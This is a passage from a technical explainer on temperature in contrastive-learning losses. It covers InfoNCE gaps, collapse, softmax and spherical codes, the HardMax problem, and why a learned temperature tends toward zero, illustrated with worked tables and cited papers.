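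Collapse does not always happen. *Mathematical Justification of Hard Negative Mining via Isometric Approximation Theorem* (2022) proposes that it depends on how many samples compete relative to the number of embedding dimensions. In its two main examples, both with 128 dimensions, training on the hardest negatives worked with batches of 72 but failed in the face-recognition system FaceNet, which had thousands of samples per batch. Two cases are weak evidence, but the proposal would predict failure for Wang and Liu's setup, which had around 120,000 stored images to compare against on ImageNet100.

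Even without collapse, an anchor has no gradient once its positive leads by 0.001, so the loss no longer pushes to widen the lead. *In Defense of the Triplet Loss for Person Re-Identification* (Hermans, Beyer and Leibe, 2017) reports a related difference in networks trained to recognise the same person in different photographs. The distances between embeddings stayed bounded with a fixed margin of 0.2, but kept growing with a smooth version of the loss, which never reaches zero. The distances could keep growing because the embeddings were not confined to a sphere.

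### Why a small positive temperature still widens the gap

InfoNCE at a positive temperature is smooth in the same way. When the positive is ahead of every negative, all the exponentials are below 1, and the loss is close to their sum. If the gap is g, then

$$\frac{e^{-g/\tau}}{M+1}\ \le\ \mathcal{L}\ \le\ M\,e^{-g/\tau}$$

The loss is therefore roughly exp(−g/τ), up to a factor that depends on the number of negatives. It is tiny when g is many times τ, but it is never zero and still falls as the gap widens. The anchors with the narrowest gaps dominate the total loss over a dataset. The next table covers three anchors with one negative each and gaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4.

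| Temperature τ | Loss at gap 0.1 | Loss at gap 0.2 | Loss at gap 0.4 | τ × log of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.018 | −0.078 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | −0.096 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 | practically 0 | −0.100 |

At τ = 0.1 the smallest gap accounts for 68% of the total loss, and at τ = 0.01 for more than 99.99%. The last column approaches minus the smallest gap. Taking the logarithm of the loss and multiplying by τ preserves order, so it doesn't change which embeddings have the lowest loss. Minimizing the total loss at a very low temperature therefore amounts to maximizing the smallest gap.

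Lowering the temperature can change which of two arrangements has the lower loss. Suppose two anchors have gaps of 0.1 and 0.9 in the first arrangement and 0.2 and 0.2 in the second. At τ = 0.2, the first has the lower total loss, 0.49 against 0.63. At τ = 0.1, the second does, 0.25 against 0.31. The zero-temperature objective is zero for both.

Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023) turned this reasoning into a proof in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*. They studied classifiers that compare an item's embedding with one unit-length vector per class. Contrastive learning corresponds to giving every training item its own class. The first step of the proof rules out collapse. If any item is at least as similar to a wrong class's vector as to its own, the total loss is at least log 2 at every temperature. If the class vectors are all different and each item's embedding equals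 its class vector, the total loss goes to zero as τ does. Below some temperature, the best embeddings must therefore place every item closer to its own class vector than to any other. With 1,000 classes, one item in each, and no two class vectors more similar than 0.5, this holds at any τ below about 0.035. The second step uses the bounds above to show that the loss-minimizing embeddings approach arrangements that make the smallest gap as wide as possible.

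*Analysis of Using Sigmoid Loss for Contrastive Learning* (2024) gives an exact formula for N matching pairs with enough dimensions to place all the items at equal distances from one another. In a family of arrangements where every anchor has the same gap g, each half of the loss is log(1 + (N − 1) exp(−g/τ)), so the arrangement with the widest gap, N/(N − 1), is best at every temperature.

Multiplying the loss by τ and letting τ go to zero gives a limiting loss that is equal for all embeddings that rank everything correctly. At small positive τ, the losses of these embeddings differ by exponentially small amounts that favor wide gaps. The embeddings that minimize the loss therefore approach ones with wide gaps as τ goes to zero, even though the limiting loss does not favor them.

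This preference is weaker in practice because the gradient shrinks along with the loss, so reaching the widest gap could take far longer than anyone trains. Rounding can then remove the preference entirely. Single-precision arithmetic rounds 1 + x to 1 when x is below about 0.00000006, so evaluating log(1 + x) directly returns exactly zero once the gap exceeds about 17τ, which is 0.17 at τ = 0.01. Beyond that gap, the computed loss is flat, like the triplet loss with margin zero.

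Mislabelled or ambiguous pairs matter more, because they keep some anchors misranked. Suppose that each anchor has one negative, and that the positive is more similar to the anchor than the negative is by g for 99% of anchors and less similar by g for the other 1%. If the network can only scale all these differences together, the average loss is lowest when g = τ log 99 ≈ 4.6τ, which is 0.46 at τ = 0.1 and 0.046 at τ = 0.01. Even a few errors that training cannot fix therefore make the gaps shrink in proportion to the temperature, as expected from Mager and colleagues' argument. The widest-gap result applies only when the network can rank every positive first.

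A very low temperature also makes the loss harder to optimise. With one negative, the curvature of the loss when the positive and negative are equally similar to the anchor is 1/(4τ²), which is 2,500 at τ = 0.01 and 0.25 at τ = 1. *TeMo* (2026) argues that the steep gradients from very similar negatives can destabilise training at a fixed low temperature, and raises the temperature for similar pairs to reduce these gradients.

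### The order of the limits

The analysis above keeps the number of negatives M fixed as τ approaches zero. Wang and Isola's theorem, which splits the loss into alignment and uniformity, instead keeps τ fixed as M grows, and the two limits give different results.

If τ goes to zero before the number of negatives M goes to infinity, the positive of a correctly ranked anchor gets all the weight and the loss goes to 0. If M goes to infinity first, the negatives together outweigh any positive, and the loss grows like log M. When the negatives are all equally similar to the anchor, their total weight equals the positive's if the positive's similarity is higher than theirs by τ log M. For SimCLR with 16,382 negatives and τ = 0.5, this threshold is 4.9, but cosine similarities can differ by at most 2, so the negatives always outweigh the positive. For CLIP at τ = 0.01 the threshold is 0.10, and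 the gap for a correctly matched pair can easily be larger.

The theorem's guarantee weakens quickly as the temperature falls, because the proof's bound on the error from using finitely many negatives includes the term exp(2/τ)/M, where M is the number of negatives. With MoCo's 65,536 negatives, this term is 0.0008 at τ = 0.5, 0.34 at τ = 0.2, about 7,400 at τ = 0.1 and about 39 million at τ = 0.07. These are worst-case figures and the true error can be much smaller, but at τ = 0.1 or below the bound no longer guarantees anything for realistic numbers of negatives.

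Wang and Isola's reading of the uniformity term as an entropy estimate suggests why. The term estimates how densely the embeddings cover the sphere by placing a bell-shaped bump about √τ wide on each one. The bumps are 0.7 wide at τ = 0.5 and 0.1 wide at τ = 0.01. Unrelated points on a high-dimensional sphere are about 1.4 apart, so at the lower temperature each bump covers few embeddings besides its own unless the number of embeddings is extremely large.

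A collapsed network still minimizes the limiting objective when M goes to infinity before τ goes to zero. Once log M is subtracted from the loss and the result is multiplied by τ, the uniformity term tends to the highest similarity that any possible negative has to the anchor. This is 1, because with unlimited negatives some will be arbitrarily close to the anchor. The limit is therefore 1 minus the average similarity of positive pairs, which measures only alignment, so mapping every input to one point is enough to minimize it. Yet at every positive temperature, however small, the best embeddings with unlimited negatives are perfectly aligned and evenly spread, provided the network can produce such an arrangement.

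## How embeddings are arranged at very low temperature

At a very low fixed temperature, the loss is lowest for embeddings whose smallest gap is as large as possible. Their arrangement depends mainly on the number of items and the sphere's dimension.

### Items as free points

Mathematicians usually study this question without the network, treating each item as a point that can move independently anywhere on the unit sphere in d dimensions. They then look for the positions that minimize the loss. A real network cannot move its embeddings independently, but a very large one can come close on its training data.

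If every item coincides with its positive and the other n − 1 items are its negatives, the average loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j\neq i} e^{(s_{ij}-1)/\tau}\Big)$$

where s_ij is the similarity between items i and j.

The free-point model comes from research on classifiers. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho kept training classifiers long after training error reached zero. The embeddings of each class shrank toward a single point, and the class points moved to equal distances from one another. The researchers called this pattern neural collapse. Contrastive learning treats each item as its own class, so the same mathematics applies to far more points.

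### Up to d + 1 points

In a regular simplex, all points are equally far from one another. The smallest examples are two opposite points, an equilateral triangle and a regular tetrahedron. When n points on the unit sphere form a regular simplex around its centre, the similarity between any two of them is −1/(n − 1). The arrangement needs n − 1 dimensions, so it fits in d dimensions whenever n is at most d + 1.

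Lu and Steinerberger (2020), in *Neural Collapse with Cross-Entropy Loss*, proved that the simplex is then the only best arrangement at every temperature. Their argument starts with one anchor and its n − 1 negatives. The exponential function curves upward, so unequal similarities give a larger sum of exponentials than equal similarities with the same average. Similar reasoning across anchors shows that all anchors should have the same average similarity to their negatives. It remains to find the lowest possible average. The sum of all n vectors has a squared length equal to n plus all the similarities between different points, counted in both directions. A squared length cannot be negative, so the average similarity is at least −1/(n − 1). Together these steps give

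$$\mathcal{L} \ \ge\ \log\Big(1 + (n-1)\,e^{-\frac{n}{(n-1)\tau}}\Big)$$

and only the simplex reaches the bound. The temperature affects how low the loss can go, but it plays no part in the conditions for reaching the bound.

The result also holds when an item and its partner can be placed independently, as with images and captions, and the best arrangement then puts the two at the same point. This depends on the softmax. *Analysis of Using Sigmoid Loss for Contrastive Learning* studied a loss that classifies each pair separately as matching or non-matching. For that loss, the simplex is best at low temperatures, but above some threshold the best arrangement puts all items at one pole and all their partners at the opposite pole.

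A simplex in 512 dimensions, a common embedding size, has at most 513 points. Training sets contain millions of items, so a simplex rarely describes the arrangement of a whole dataset.

### Infinitely many points

Wang and Isola proved that when τ is instead held fixed and the number of negatives is unlimited, the best embeddings are spread perfectly evenly over the sphere. Lu and Steinerberger proved a version for points that can be placed anywhere on the sphere. As the number of points n grows, with the temperature and dimension fixed, the share of points that the best arrangement places in any region approaches that region's share of the total area.

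They also showed that some sets of n points match a perfectly even spread's average of exp(s/τ) over all pairs to within exp(−c n log n), where c depends on τ and d. This bound is extremely small even for moderate n. Once neighbouring points are much closer together than √τ, the width of the bump around each embedding, their exact spacing hardly affects the loss.

Lowering τ with the number of points fixed makes the kernel bump around each point narrower than the spacing between points, so the distances between neighbours determine almost the entire loss.

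### The HardMax problem

Few exact results are known for finite numbers of points above d + 1. *Mini-Batch Optimization of Contrastive Loss* (Cho, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2023) solves the case of 2d points, assuming that partners coincide and that every point has another point directly opposite it. The best arrangement is then the cross-polytope, which has two opposite points on each of d perpendicular axes and is an octahedron in three dimensions. The paper leaves the other cases open.

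Jiang and colleagues made the general case easier by letting the temperature approach zero. Write h_k for the embedding of item k as an anchor and w_k for the embedding of its positive. They call the following the HardMax problem:

$$\min_{w,\,h}\ \max_{k}\ \max_{j\neq k}\ \langle w_j - w_k,\ h_k\rangle$$

The expression in brackets is the anchor's similarity to negative j minus its similarity to its positive. The largest such difference over all anchors is minus the smallest gap, so solving the HardMax problem maximizes the smallest gap.

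In their Lemma 3.1, the widest-gap result is that any arrangement the loss-minimizing ones approach as τ goes to zero solves the HardMax problem. The proof shows that, for every arrangement that ranks all positives first, τ times the logarithm of the total loss differs from the HardMax objective by at most τ log(n(n − 1)). With a million items and τ = 0.01, this bound is 0.28, which is large compared with the gaps involved. It is a worst-case bound, so the minimizers may be much closer to a HardMax solution than it guarantees. In a numerical test with seven points in three dimensions, the smallest angle between points in the loss-minimizing arrangement converged to the HardMax value as τ fell.

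The lemma implies that the minimizers approach HardMax solutions as the temperature goes to zero, but not that they can approach every HardMax solution. Some HardMax solutions may have a higher loss than others at every small temperature, in which case the minimizers never approach them.

### Why the solutions are softmax codes

Suppose the positives w₁ to w_n are fixed, and consider the best position for one anchor h_k. Let p be the point closest to w_k in the convex hull of the other positives, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

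The anchor's gap is the smallest value of ⟨w_k − w_j, h_k⟩ over the negatives. The point p is a weighted average of negatives, so the gap is at most ⟨w_k − p, h_k⟩. Because h_k has length one, this is at most the distance from w_k to p. The anchor reaches this bound when it points from p to w_k, because the convex region then lies on the far side of the plane through p perpendicular to that direction.

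An anchor's widest possible gap is therefore the distance from its positive to the convex hull of the other positives. A softmax code is an arrangement of the positives that makes the smallest of these distances as large as possible. Jiang and colleagues proved that the positives in every HardMax solution form a softmax code, and that every softmax code extends to a HardMax solution.

They found the form of softmax codes in three cases:

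| Number of points n and dimension d | Softmax code | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Any n, d = 2 | Points evenly spaced on the circle | 1 − cos(360°/n) |
| n up to d + 1 | Regular simplex | n/(n − 1) |
| n from d + 2 to 2d | For example, any n corners of a cross-polytope | 1 |

On a circle, the smallest gap shrinks quickly, from 1 for four points to 0.19 for ten and 0.02 for thirty.

### Softmax codes and spherical codes

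A spherical code maximizes the smallest distance between any two points, which is the same as minimizing the highest similarity. Finding one is called the Tammes problem, after a botanist who studied the openings on pollen grains in 1930. A softmax code instead maximizes the smallest distance from any point to the convex hull of the others. If the highest similarity between two points is s, that distance is between 1 − s and √(2(1 − s)).

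Softmax codes and spherical codes are the same when each anchor must coincide with its positive. The gap is then 1 minus the anchor's highest similarity to a negative, so the arrangement that maximizes the smallest gap is a spherical code. Letting anchors move away from their positives can't lower this maximum, but it might raise it. Jiang and colleagues conjectured that it never does and that the two codes are always the same. They proved this for d = 2 and for up to d + 1 points. If the conjecture fails for some larger number of points, perfect alignment might not be optimal for that number at very low temperature.

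Some codes contain rattlers, which are points with more room than the minimum, so they can move a little without changing the smallest gap. Among 182 known spherical codes with more than 2d points in d ≥ 3 dimensions, 31 have rattlers.

If a positive is not a rattler, the HardMax problem fixes the best anchor position exactly, so all its anchors end up at one point. Jiang and colleagues proved this collapse only for non-rattlers. At a small positive temperature, the loss still favours some positions for a rattler over others, but only weakly, because the preference comes from wider gaps, whose contribution to the loss is exponentially smaller.

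### From d + 2 to 2d points

Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026), in *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* ("orthoplex" is another name for the cross-polytope), settled the conjecture for d + 2 to 2d points. They proved that in this range the softmax codes are exactly the spherical codes, and that both consist of all arrangements in which no two points have a positive similarity.

One half of the proof assumes that no similarity is positive. Then, for any given point, all the others lie on or beyond the plane through the centre perpendicular to that point's vector. Their convex hull does too, so its distance from the given point is at least 1, which is also the maximum for more than d + 1 points.

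The converse uses Radon's theorem, by which any d + 2 or more points can be split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap. If the overlap does not contain the centre of the sphere, some point is closer than 1 to the hull of the others. If it does, suppose two points x and y form an angle θ of less than 90° at the centre. The group without x has the centre in its hull, so the hull of all the points except x contains the line segment from the centre to y. The distance from x to that segment is at most sin θ, which is less than 1.

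They also proved that codes in this range have no rattlers and that every anchor coincides with its positive in every HardMax solution. Perfect alignment is therefore optimal in this range in the zero-temperature limit.

However, many different arrangements satisfy the condition. For example, five points in three dimensions can sit at the two poles and at any three points on the equator that are at least 90° apart. All of these arrangements have a smallest gap of 1, so they are equally good solutions to the HardMax problem, but their losses differ at any positive temperature.

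Alcala and colleagues compared the losses of these codes when each anchor coincides with its positive. In the best codes, the points form n − d regular simplexes that lie in mutually perpendicular subspaces and together span all d dimensions. The temperature determines the sizes of the simplexes. Below a threshold that depends on n, the best code has one large simplex, and all the other points form opposite pairs. Above a second, higher threshold, the simplexes are as equal in size as possible.

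### Six points in four dimensions

The smallest example in which the temperature matters has six points in four dimensions. The points form two simplexes, either a regular tetrahedron in three dimensions and an opposite pair along the fourth, or two equilateral triangles in perpendicular planes.

| | Tetrahedron and opposite pair | Two triangles |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs at similarity 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Other pairs | 6 at −1/3, 1 at −1 | 6 at −1/2 |
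| Sum of squared similarities over all 15 pairs | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Loss at τ = 0.1 | 0.000124 | 0.000137 |
| Loss at τ = 0.25 | 0.0569 | 0.0582 |
| Loss at τ = 0.5 | 0.40912 | 0.40918 |
| Loss at τ = 1 | 0.9373 | 0.9361 |

The tetrahedron with its opposite pair has the lower loss when τ is below about 0.51, and the two triangles have the lower loss above that.

At low temperature only the closest negatives matter, and in both arrangements these have similarity 0. The tetrahedron arrangement has 8 such pairs and the triangles have 9, so as τ goes to zero, the tetrahedron arrangement's loss approaches 8/9 of the triangles' loss.

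At high temperature all pairs count almost equally. The main term of the loss depends on the sum of the similarities, which is −3 in both arrangements, so the next term determines which has the lower loss. Lu and Steinerberger showed that this term grows with the sum of the squared similarities. If that sum covers all ordered pairs and includes each point's similarity to itself, it is at least n²/d, which is 9 for six points in four dimensions. The sum is 9 for the two triangles and 9.33 for the tetrahedron arrangement. The triangles have the lower loss because none of their similarities is as extreme as the −1 between the opposite pair in the tetrahedron arrangement.

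The comparison covers only softmax codes, so at high temperature some other arrangement could have a lower loss than either. It is not known how the best arrangement changes between the two extremes, or what form softmax codes take for most numbers of points above 2d.

### A test with a trained network

Jiang and colleagues tested their predictions on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet18. They reduced its embeddings to 10 dimensions, so that the 100 classes could not form a simplex, and scaled both the embeddings and the class vectors to length one. They trained one network at each of several temperatures and measured how much the embeddings varied within a class, how well the class vectors matched the average embeddings of their classes, and how far each class vector was from the convex hull of the others.

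At relatively small temperatures, the variation within classes approached zero, and the class vectors came to match the class averages. The smallest distance to a convex hull also approached the best value found by numerical optimization. Small temperatures were necessary both for this pattern and for high test accuracy. On a face dataset with 10,000 identities and 512 dimensions, the smallest distance at the end of training rose steadily as the temperature fell.

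These networks were classifiers trained with labels, so each of the 100 points had 500 training images. Contrastive training has one point per image and no labels, and its negatives include other images of the same class. The experiment therefore shows that a real network can come close to a softmax code, but under easier conditions than in contrastive training.

The unit-length constraint also affected the arrangement. Jiang and colleagues trained a network on 30 classes in two dimensions and replaced the constraint with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The class averages then had unequal lengths and uneven spacing.

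### How many points fit

Adding points narrows the smallest gap that a softmax code can achieve, and adding dimensions widens it. Jiang and colleagues proved that n points in d dimensions can always have a smallest gap of at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2\pi}{(d+2)\,n^2}\right)^{1/(d-1)}$$

The formula holds once n exceeds a small multiple of √d.

The proof places points on the sphere one after another, each farther than a chosen distance from all earlier ones, until no more fit. Every spot on the sphere is then within that distance of some point, so caps of that radius around the points cover the sphere. The number of points is therefore at least the area of the sphere divided by the area of one cap. The bound on the distance to a convex hull then follows from the bound on the distance between points.

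| Dimensions | Guaranteed smallest gap, 1 million points | Guaranteed smallest gap, 400 million points |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 128 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| 512 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The best possible gap can be larger than these values, but with more than d + 1 points it cannot exceed 1. Jiang and colleagues also give an upper bound that depends on n and d, but for a million points in 512 dimensions it is almost 2, which is weaker than the limit of 1. Multiplying the number of points by 400 hardly changes the guaranteed gap in 512 dimensions. The number of dimensions needed for a given gap grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of points.

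Space on the sphere does not limit a large image-text model at low temperature. At τ = 0.01, with 400 million equally similar negatives, the positive gets half the softmax weight when its similarity to the anchor exceeds theirs by 0.20, and 512 dimensions have room for a gap of 0.46. If trained gaps are much narrower than 0.46, the data and the network must be responsible.

Jiang and colleagues also trained a larger network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet with different embedding sizes. As they reduced the number of dimensions, the test accuracy and the largest possible value of the smallest gap both declined slowly, and their curves had nearly the same shape. The narrower gaps may not have caused the drop in accuracy, since smaller embeddings also carry less information about the image.

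### Which item sits where

The free-point loss depends only on the set of positions, so every assignment of items to positions gives the same loss, provided partners stay together. The assignment doesn't matter in a simplex, where all the positions are the same distance apart. With more than d + 1 points, some positions are closer together than others, and the assignment determines which items become neighbours.

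Jiang and colleagues tested how much the assignment of classes to positions matters by training a ResNet18 with two-dimensional embeddings on four CIFAR-10 classes (automobile, cat, dog and truck). The best arrangement of the class vectors is a square, and there are three distinct ways to place the classes on its corners. For each one, they fixed the class vectors and trained the rest of the network. Test accuracy was 89.95% when cat and dog were on opposite corners, and 91.90% and 92.13% in the two arrangements where they were neighbours.

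When the class vectors were free to move, all five training runs made cat and dog neighbours. This is weak evidence, since two of the three possible placements do so and five random placements would all do so about 13% of the time. An experiment with six classes gives stronger evidence. All five runs put cat next to dog, automobile next to truck, and deer next to horse, which a random order around the circle would do about 13% of the time in a single run and about once in 24,000 tries in all five. A bad placement also lowered accuracy more with six classes. Accuracy was 86.37% when these pairs were far apart, compared with 91.60% and 91.95% for two other placements.

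The classes' positions in these free runs came from the network, which tends to give similar images similar embeddings, and from how training adjusts it. Minimizing the free-point loss cannot have determined these positions, because that loss is the same for every assignment.

*Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows that the loss can completely fail to determine what the embeddings are useful for. In its artificial dataset, each item is a list of +1s and −1s, and its class depends only on the first few entries. The altered copies of each item keep those entries unchanged and shrink the rest by a random factor.

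| Embedding | Contrastive loss | Accuracy on the classes |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed to be useful | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed to be misleading | 4.939 | 50% |
| Small neural network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Small neural network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear map | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The two constructed embeddings have the same loss, but one separates the classes perfectly and the other does no better than guessing. The linear map had the highest loss of the five but almost perfect accuracy, because it is too simple to represent the misleading solution. Weight decay changed the accuracy by 15 points and the loss by 0.001.

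The misleading embedding is possible because altered copies of different items never look the same. Shrinking preserves the signs of the entries, so a flexible enough network can recover the original item from any copy and place its embedding anywhere. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025) point out in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* that photographs are different. Tight crops of two cars can both show little more than a tyre, and the network must give these near-identical crops similar embeddings. Alignment then pulls the other crops of both cars toward them, so the cars end up close together even though the loss treats them as negatives.

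Zhang, Wang and Wang proved that without suitable positive pairs, embeddings with perfect alignment and uniformity may still classify no better than chance. Stronger augmentation increases the overlap within a class, but beyond some strength it also makes items of different classes look alike. Even in a perfect softmax code, the order of similarities between different items therefore comes from the network and the data augmentation.

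### Limits of the free-point model

A real network may be unable to produce the best arrangement. Wang and Isola note that perfect uniformity can be impossible when the data vary along fewer dimensions than the sphere has. A network that embeds such data smoothly covers only a thin part of the sphere.

The model also compares every item with every other, whereas training compares only the items within a batch. Cho and colleagues proved that averaging the loss over all possible batches gives the same best arrangement as a single batch containing all the items. Their proof covers up to d + 1 items and, under their two assumptions, 2d items. With batches of two pairs and at most d + 1 items, leaving out even one possible batch changes the best arrangement.

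If batches stay the same throughout training, each can form its own simplex, and nothing pushes items from different batches apart. *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* (2025) analyses this case. The average similarity between different items is still −1/(n − 1), but the individual similarities vary. With 1,024 items in batches of 32, similarities within a batch are −0.03, while those between batches average 0 and can be strongly positive for some pairs. Random shuffling reduces the problem because any two items can then share a batch, but in a large dataset a given pair may do so rarely or never.

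The theorems describe the lowest possible loss but do not guarantee that training reaches it. At τ = 0.1 the two arrangements of six points differ in loss by about 0.00001, so a training run could end up in either.

The model also assumes that every item can be separated from all the others, so that even two photographs of the same beagle get well-separated points. Duplicates and mislabelled pairs break this assumption, and the widest-gap result then fails. The results apply only to a fixed temperature, not to one adjusted during training.

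## Why a learned temperature tends to fall toward zero

Whether a learned temperature rises or falls during training depends mainly on how many anchors rank their positive first.

### The gradient in the temperature

For one anchor, write s̄ for the average similarity of all candidates, including the positive, weighted by their softmax probabilities:

$$\bar{s} = p_+ s_+ + \sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j s_j$$

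The loss is −s₊/τ + log Z. Differentiating the first term with respect to τ gives s₊/τ², and differentiating the second gives −s̄/τ², so

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \tau} = \frac{s_+ - \bar{s}}{\tau^2}$$

Training moves a parameter against its gradient, so the temperature falls when the positive's similarity is above the weighted average and rises when it is below.

At a high temperature all candidates have similar weights, so s̄ is close to the plain average and most positives exceed it. Lowering the temperature shifts weight to the most similar candidates and moves s̄ toward the highest similarity. The table shows s₊ − s̄ for two anchors that both have negatives at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1.

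| Temperature τ | s₊ − s̄, positive at 0.8 | s₊ − s̄, positive at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.077 |
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.014 |
| 0.01 | 0.0000000004 | −0.050 |

The first anchor is more similar to its positive than to any negative, so its gradient lowers τ at every temperature, though the gradient is almost zero at τ = 0.01. The second anchor is more similar to one negative than to its positive. Its gradient lowers τ at τ = 1 and raises it at τ = 0.1, and its loss is lowest at τ ≈ 0.17.

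Training usually raises τ at first. In an untrained network, positives are on average no more similar to their anchors than negatives are, so their mean similarity is below the softmax-weighted average, which always exceeds the plain average unless all similarities are equal. Once the positives' mean similarity rises above the weighted average, the gradient reverses and τ starts to fall.

### When the best temperature is exactly zero

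The loss has a simpler shape as a function of the inverse temperature β = 1/τ. Its first two derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \beta} = \bar{s} - s_+, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}}{\partial \beta^2} = \mathrm{Var}_p(s)$$

where the variance is that of all the candidates' similarities, weighted by their softmax probabilities. A variance cannot be negative, so the loss is convex in β. The average over many anchors is convex too, and so is the sum of the two halves of an image-text loss. With frozen embeddings, gradient descent on β therefore cannot get stuck in a local minimum. The loss is not convex in τ itself. With one negative and a correct ranking, for example, it is almost flat near τ = 0, then rises and levels off at log 2.

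As β goes to infinity, an anchor's slope s̄ − s₊ approaches the highest similarity among all its candidates minus the positive's similarity. This limit is zero if no negative is more similar to the anchor than the positive is. Otherwise, it is the most similar negative's similarity minus the positive's.

If every anchor ranks its positive first, the slope is negative at every finite β, so the average loss keeps falling as β grows and the best temperature is exactly zero. If even one anchor is misranked, the average slope eventually becomes positive and the loss starts to rise. The best temperature is then above zero, at the value where the average of s₊ equals the average of s̄. In the unusual case where positives are on average no more similar to their anchors than the other candidates are, the best β is zero, which means an infinite temperature.

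A tie for first place does not count as a misranking here, because the anchor's loss still falls as τ decreases, though toward a limit above zero.

Training applies this criterion to random batches, where most misrankings don't show up. With 400 million pairs and batches of 32,768, a given negative appears in about one in 12,000 of the batches that contain a given anchor. If only one negative in the whole dataset is closer to an anchor than its positive is, the positive therefore ranks first in almost every batch. Such an anchor is enough to keep the best temperature above zero, but only slightly.

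### How the error rate sets the temperature

Suppose again that each anchor has one negative, but that the gap is now fixed and the temperature can change. The positive leads by g for most anchors and trails by g for a share ε of them. The average loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\log(1+e^{-g\beta}) + \varepsilon\log(1+e^{g\beta})$$

Its derivative is zero when exp(gβ) = (1 − ε)/ε, so the best temperature is

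$$\tau^* = \frac{g}{\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}$$

At this temperature, the softmax gives the positive of a correctly ranked anchor probability 1 − ε. The positive ranks first for the same share of anchors, so the softmax's confidence matches its accuracy.

With M equally similar negatives and a small ε, the same calculation gives τ* ≈ g/log(M/ε). The result is nearly the same whether a misranked anchor has one closer negative or thousands, because even one receives almost all the weight at these temperatures. The table uses g = 0.2.

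| Share of misranked anchors | Best τ, one negative | Best τ, 32,767 negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.091 | 0.016 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.044 | 0.013 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.022 | 0.010 |
| 1 in a million | 0.014 | 0.008 |

The best temperature depends only logarithmically on the error rate, so with one negative, cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 only halves the best temperature. The size of the errors also has little effect. With one negative and an error rate of 1 in 100, the best temperature rises only from 0.044 to about 0.05 if the misranked anchors trail by 0.4 instead of 0.2.

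With a gap of 0.2 and a batch the size of CLIP's, the temperature is near 0.01 over a wide range of error rates, so a learned value near 0.01 is not evidence that the network ranks every positive first.

Even when the best temperature is zero, plain gradient descent on β approaches it very slowly. With one negative and a gap g, the gradient shrinks like exp(−gβ), so β grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Adam, which Radford and colleagues used to train CLIP, rescales each gradient so that a parameter changing steadily in one direction moves by about the learning rate per step. CLIP stores the logarithm of β, which has to rise by only 1.9 to take τ from 0.07 to 0.01. At a learning rate of 0.0005, that would take about 4,000 of CLIP's roughly 390,000 training steps.

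Weight decay pulls parameters toward zero, so it could oppose this movement if applied to the logarithm of β, where it would pull τ toward 1, but it would pull τ toward 0 if applied to τ itself. OpenCLIP, the main open reimplementation of CLIP, exempts the temperature from weight decay, and *FastCLIP* (2024), a method for training such models with limited resources, does the same.

### Temperature and the spread of the embeddings

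The best temperature is also proportional to the gap, so a low value may mean only that the gaps are narrow. In many cases the network can narrow all gaps without raising the loss, as long as the temperature falls by the same factor. For any number c between 0 and 1, multiplying every embedding by √c and adding one extra coordinate equal to √(1 − c) keeps each embedding at length one and changes each similarity s to cs + 1 − c. All differences between similarities shrink by the factor c, so the loss at temperature cτ equals the original loss at τ, and the ranking is the same.

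As long as the sphere has an unused dimension, the loss therefore determines the ratio of τ to the spread of the similarities, but not τ itself. The network can also adapt the spread of its similarities to a fixed temperature. *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* (2023) compared CLIP models trained at fixed temperatures of 0.07 and 0.01. Within batches of 64 pairs from MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, the similarities of positive pairs exceeded those of negative pairs by smaller margins in the model trained at 0.01.

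### A theorem for a jointly learned temperature

The ranking criterion covers frozen embeddings, while Gui, Ma and Ma (2025), in *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables*, analysed training that optimizes the embeddings and the temperature together. They assumed unlimited data and negatives, and defined similarity as the dot product divided by the average lengths of the two kinds of embedding, rather than as cosine similarity.

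They also divided the total weight in the denominator by the number of candidates. This subtracts the loss of random guessing, so their loss can fall below zero, and with unlimited negatives it has no lower bound. If partners coincide and the embeddings vary continuously, the loss goes to minus infinity as τ goes to zero. Many very different embeddings reach this limit, so the plain loss cannot rank them.

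Mutual information has the same problem. It is infinite whenever partners coincide and vary continuously, whether the embeddings trace a curve or cover a surface. Gui and colleagues therefore divided the embedding space into K small cells of equal volume and replaced each embedding with one representative point of its cell, which makes both the loss and the mutual information finite. They then compared encoders as K grew.

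An encoder pair is a near-minimizer if, at some temperature no lower than a floor ε(η), its loss on fine grids is within 2η of the best value the mutual information allows. The floor excludes encoders that do well only at zero temperature, which training never reaches, and it shrinks to zero as the tolerance η does. The minimizers are the encoder pairs that are near-minimizers at every tolerance.

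The theorem rests on two assumptions. The encoders can be any measurable functions, which is an idealisation of very large networks. And at least one ideal pair of encoders must exist, meaning one with these properties:

- The two embeddings of every matching pair coincide after scaling, and no two items in the data are more similar than a matching pair.
- On fine grids, the embeddings retain as much of the mutual information between the two kinds of data as any encoders could.

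Under these assumptions, every minimizer gives all positive pairs the same similarity, and no negative pair has a higher one. Every minimizer also retains the maximum mutual information, and its loss increases with τ, so the best temperature is zero. The results on similarity and temperature fit the ranking criterion, because the assumptions guarantee that some encoders never rank a positive below a negative.

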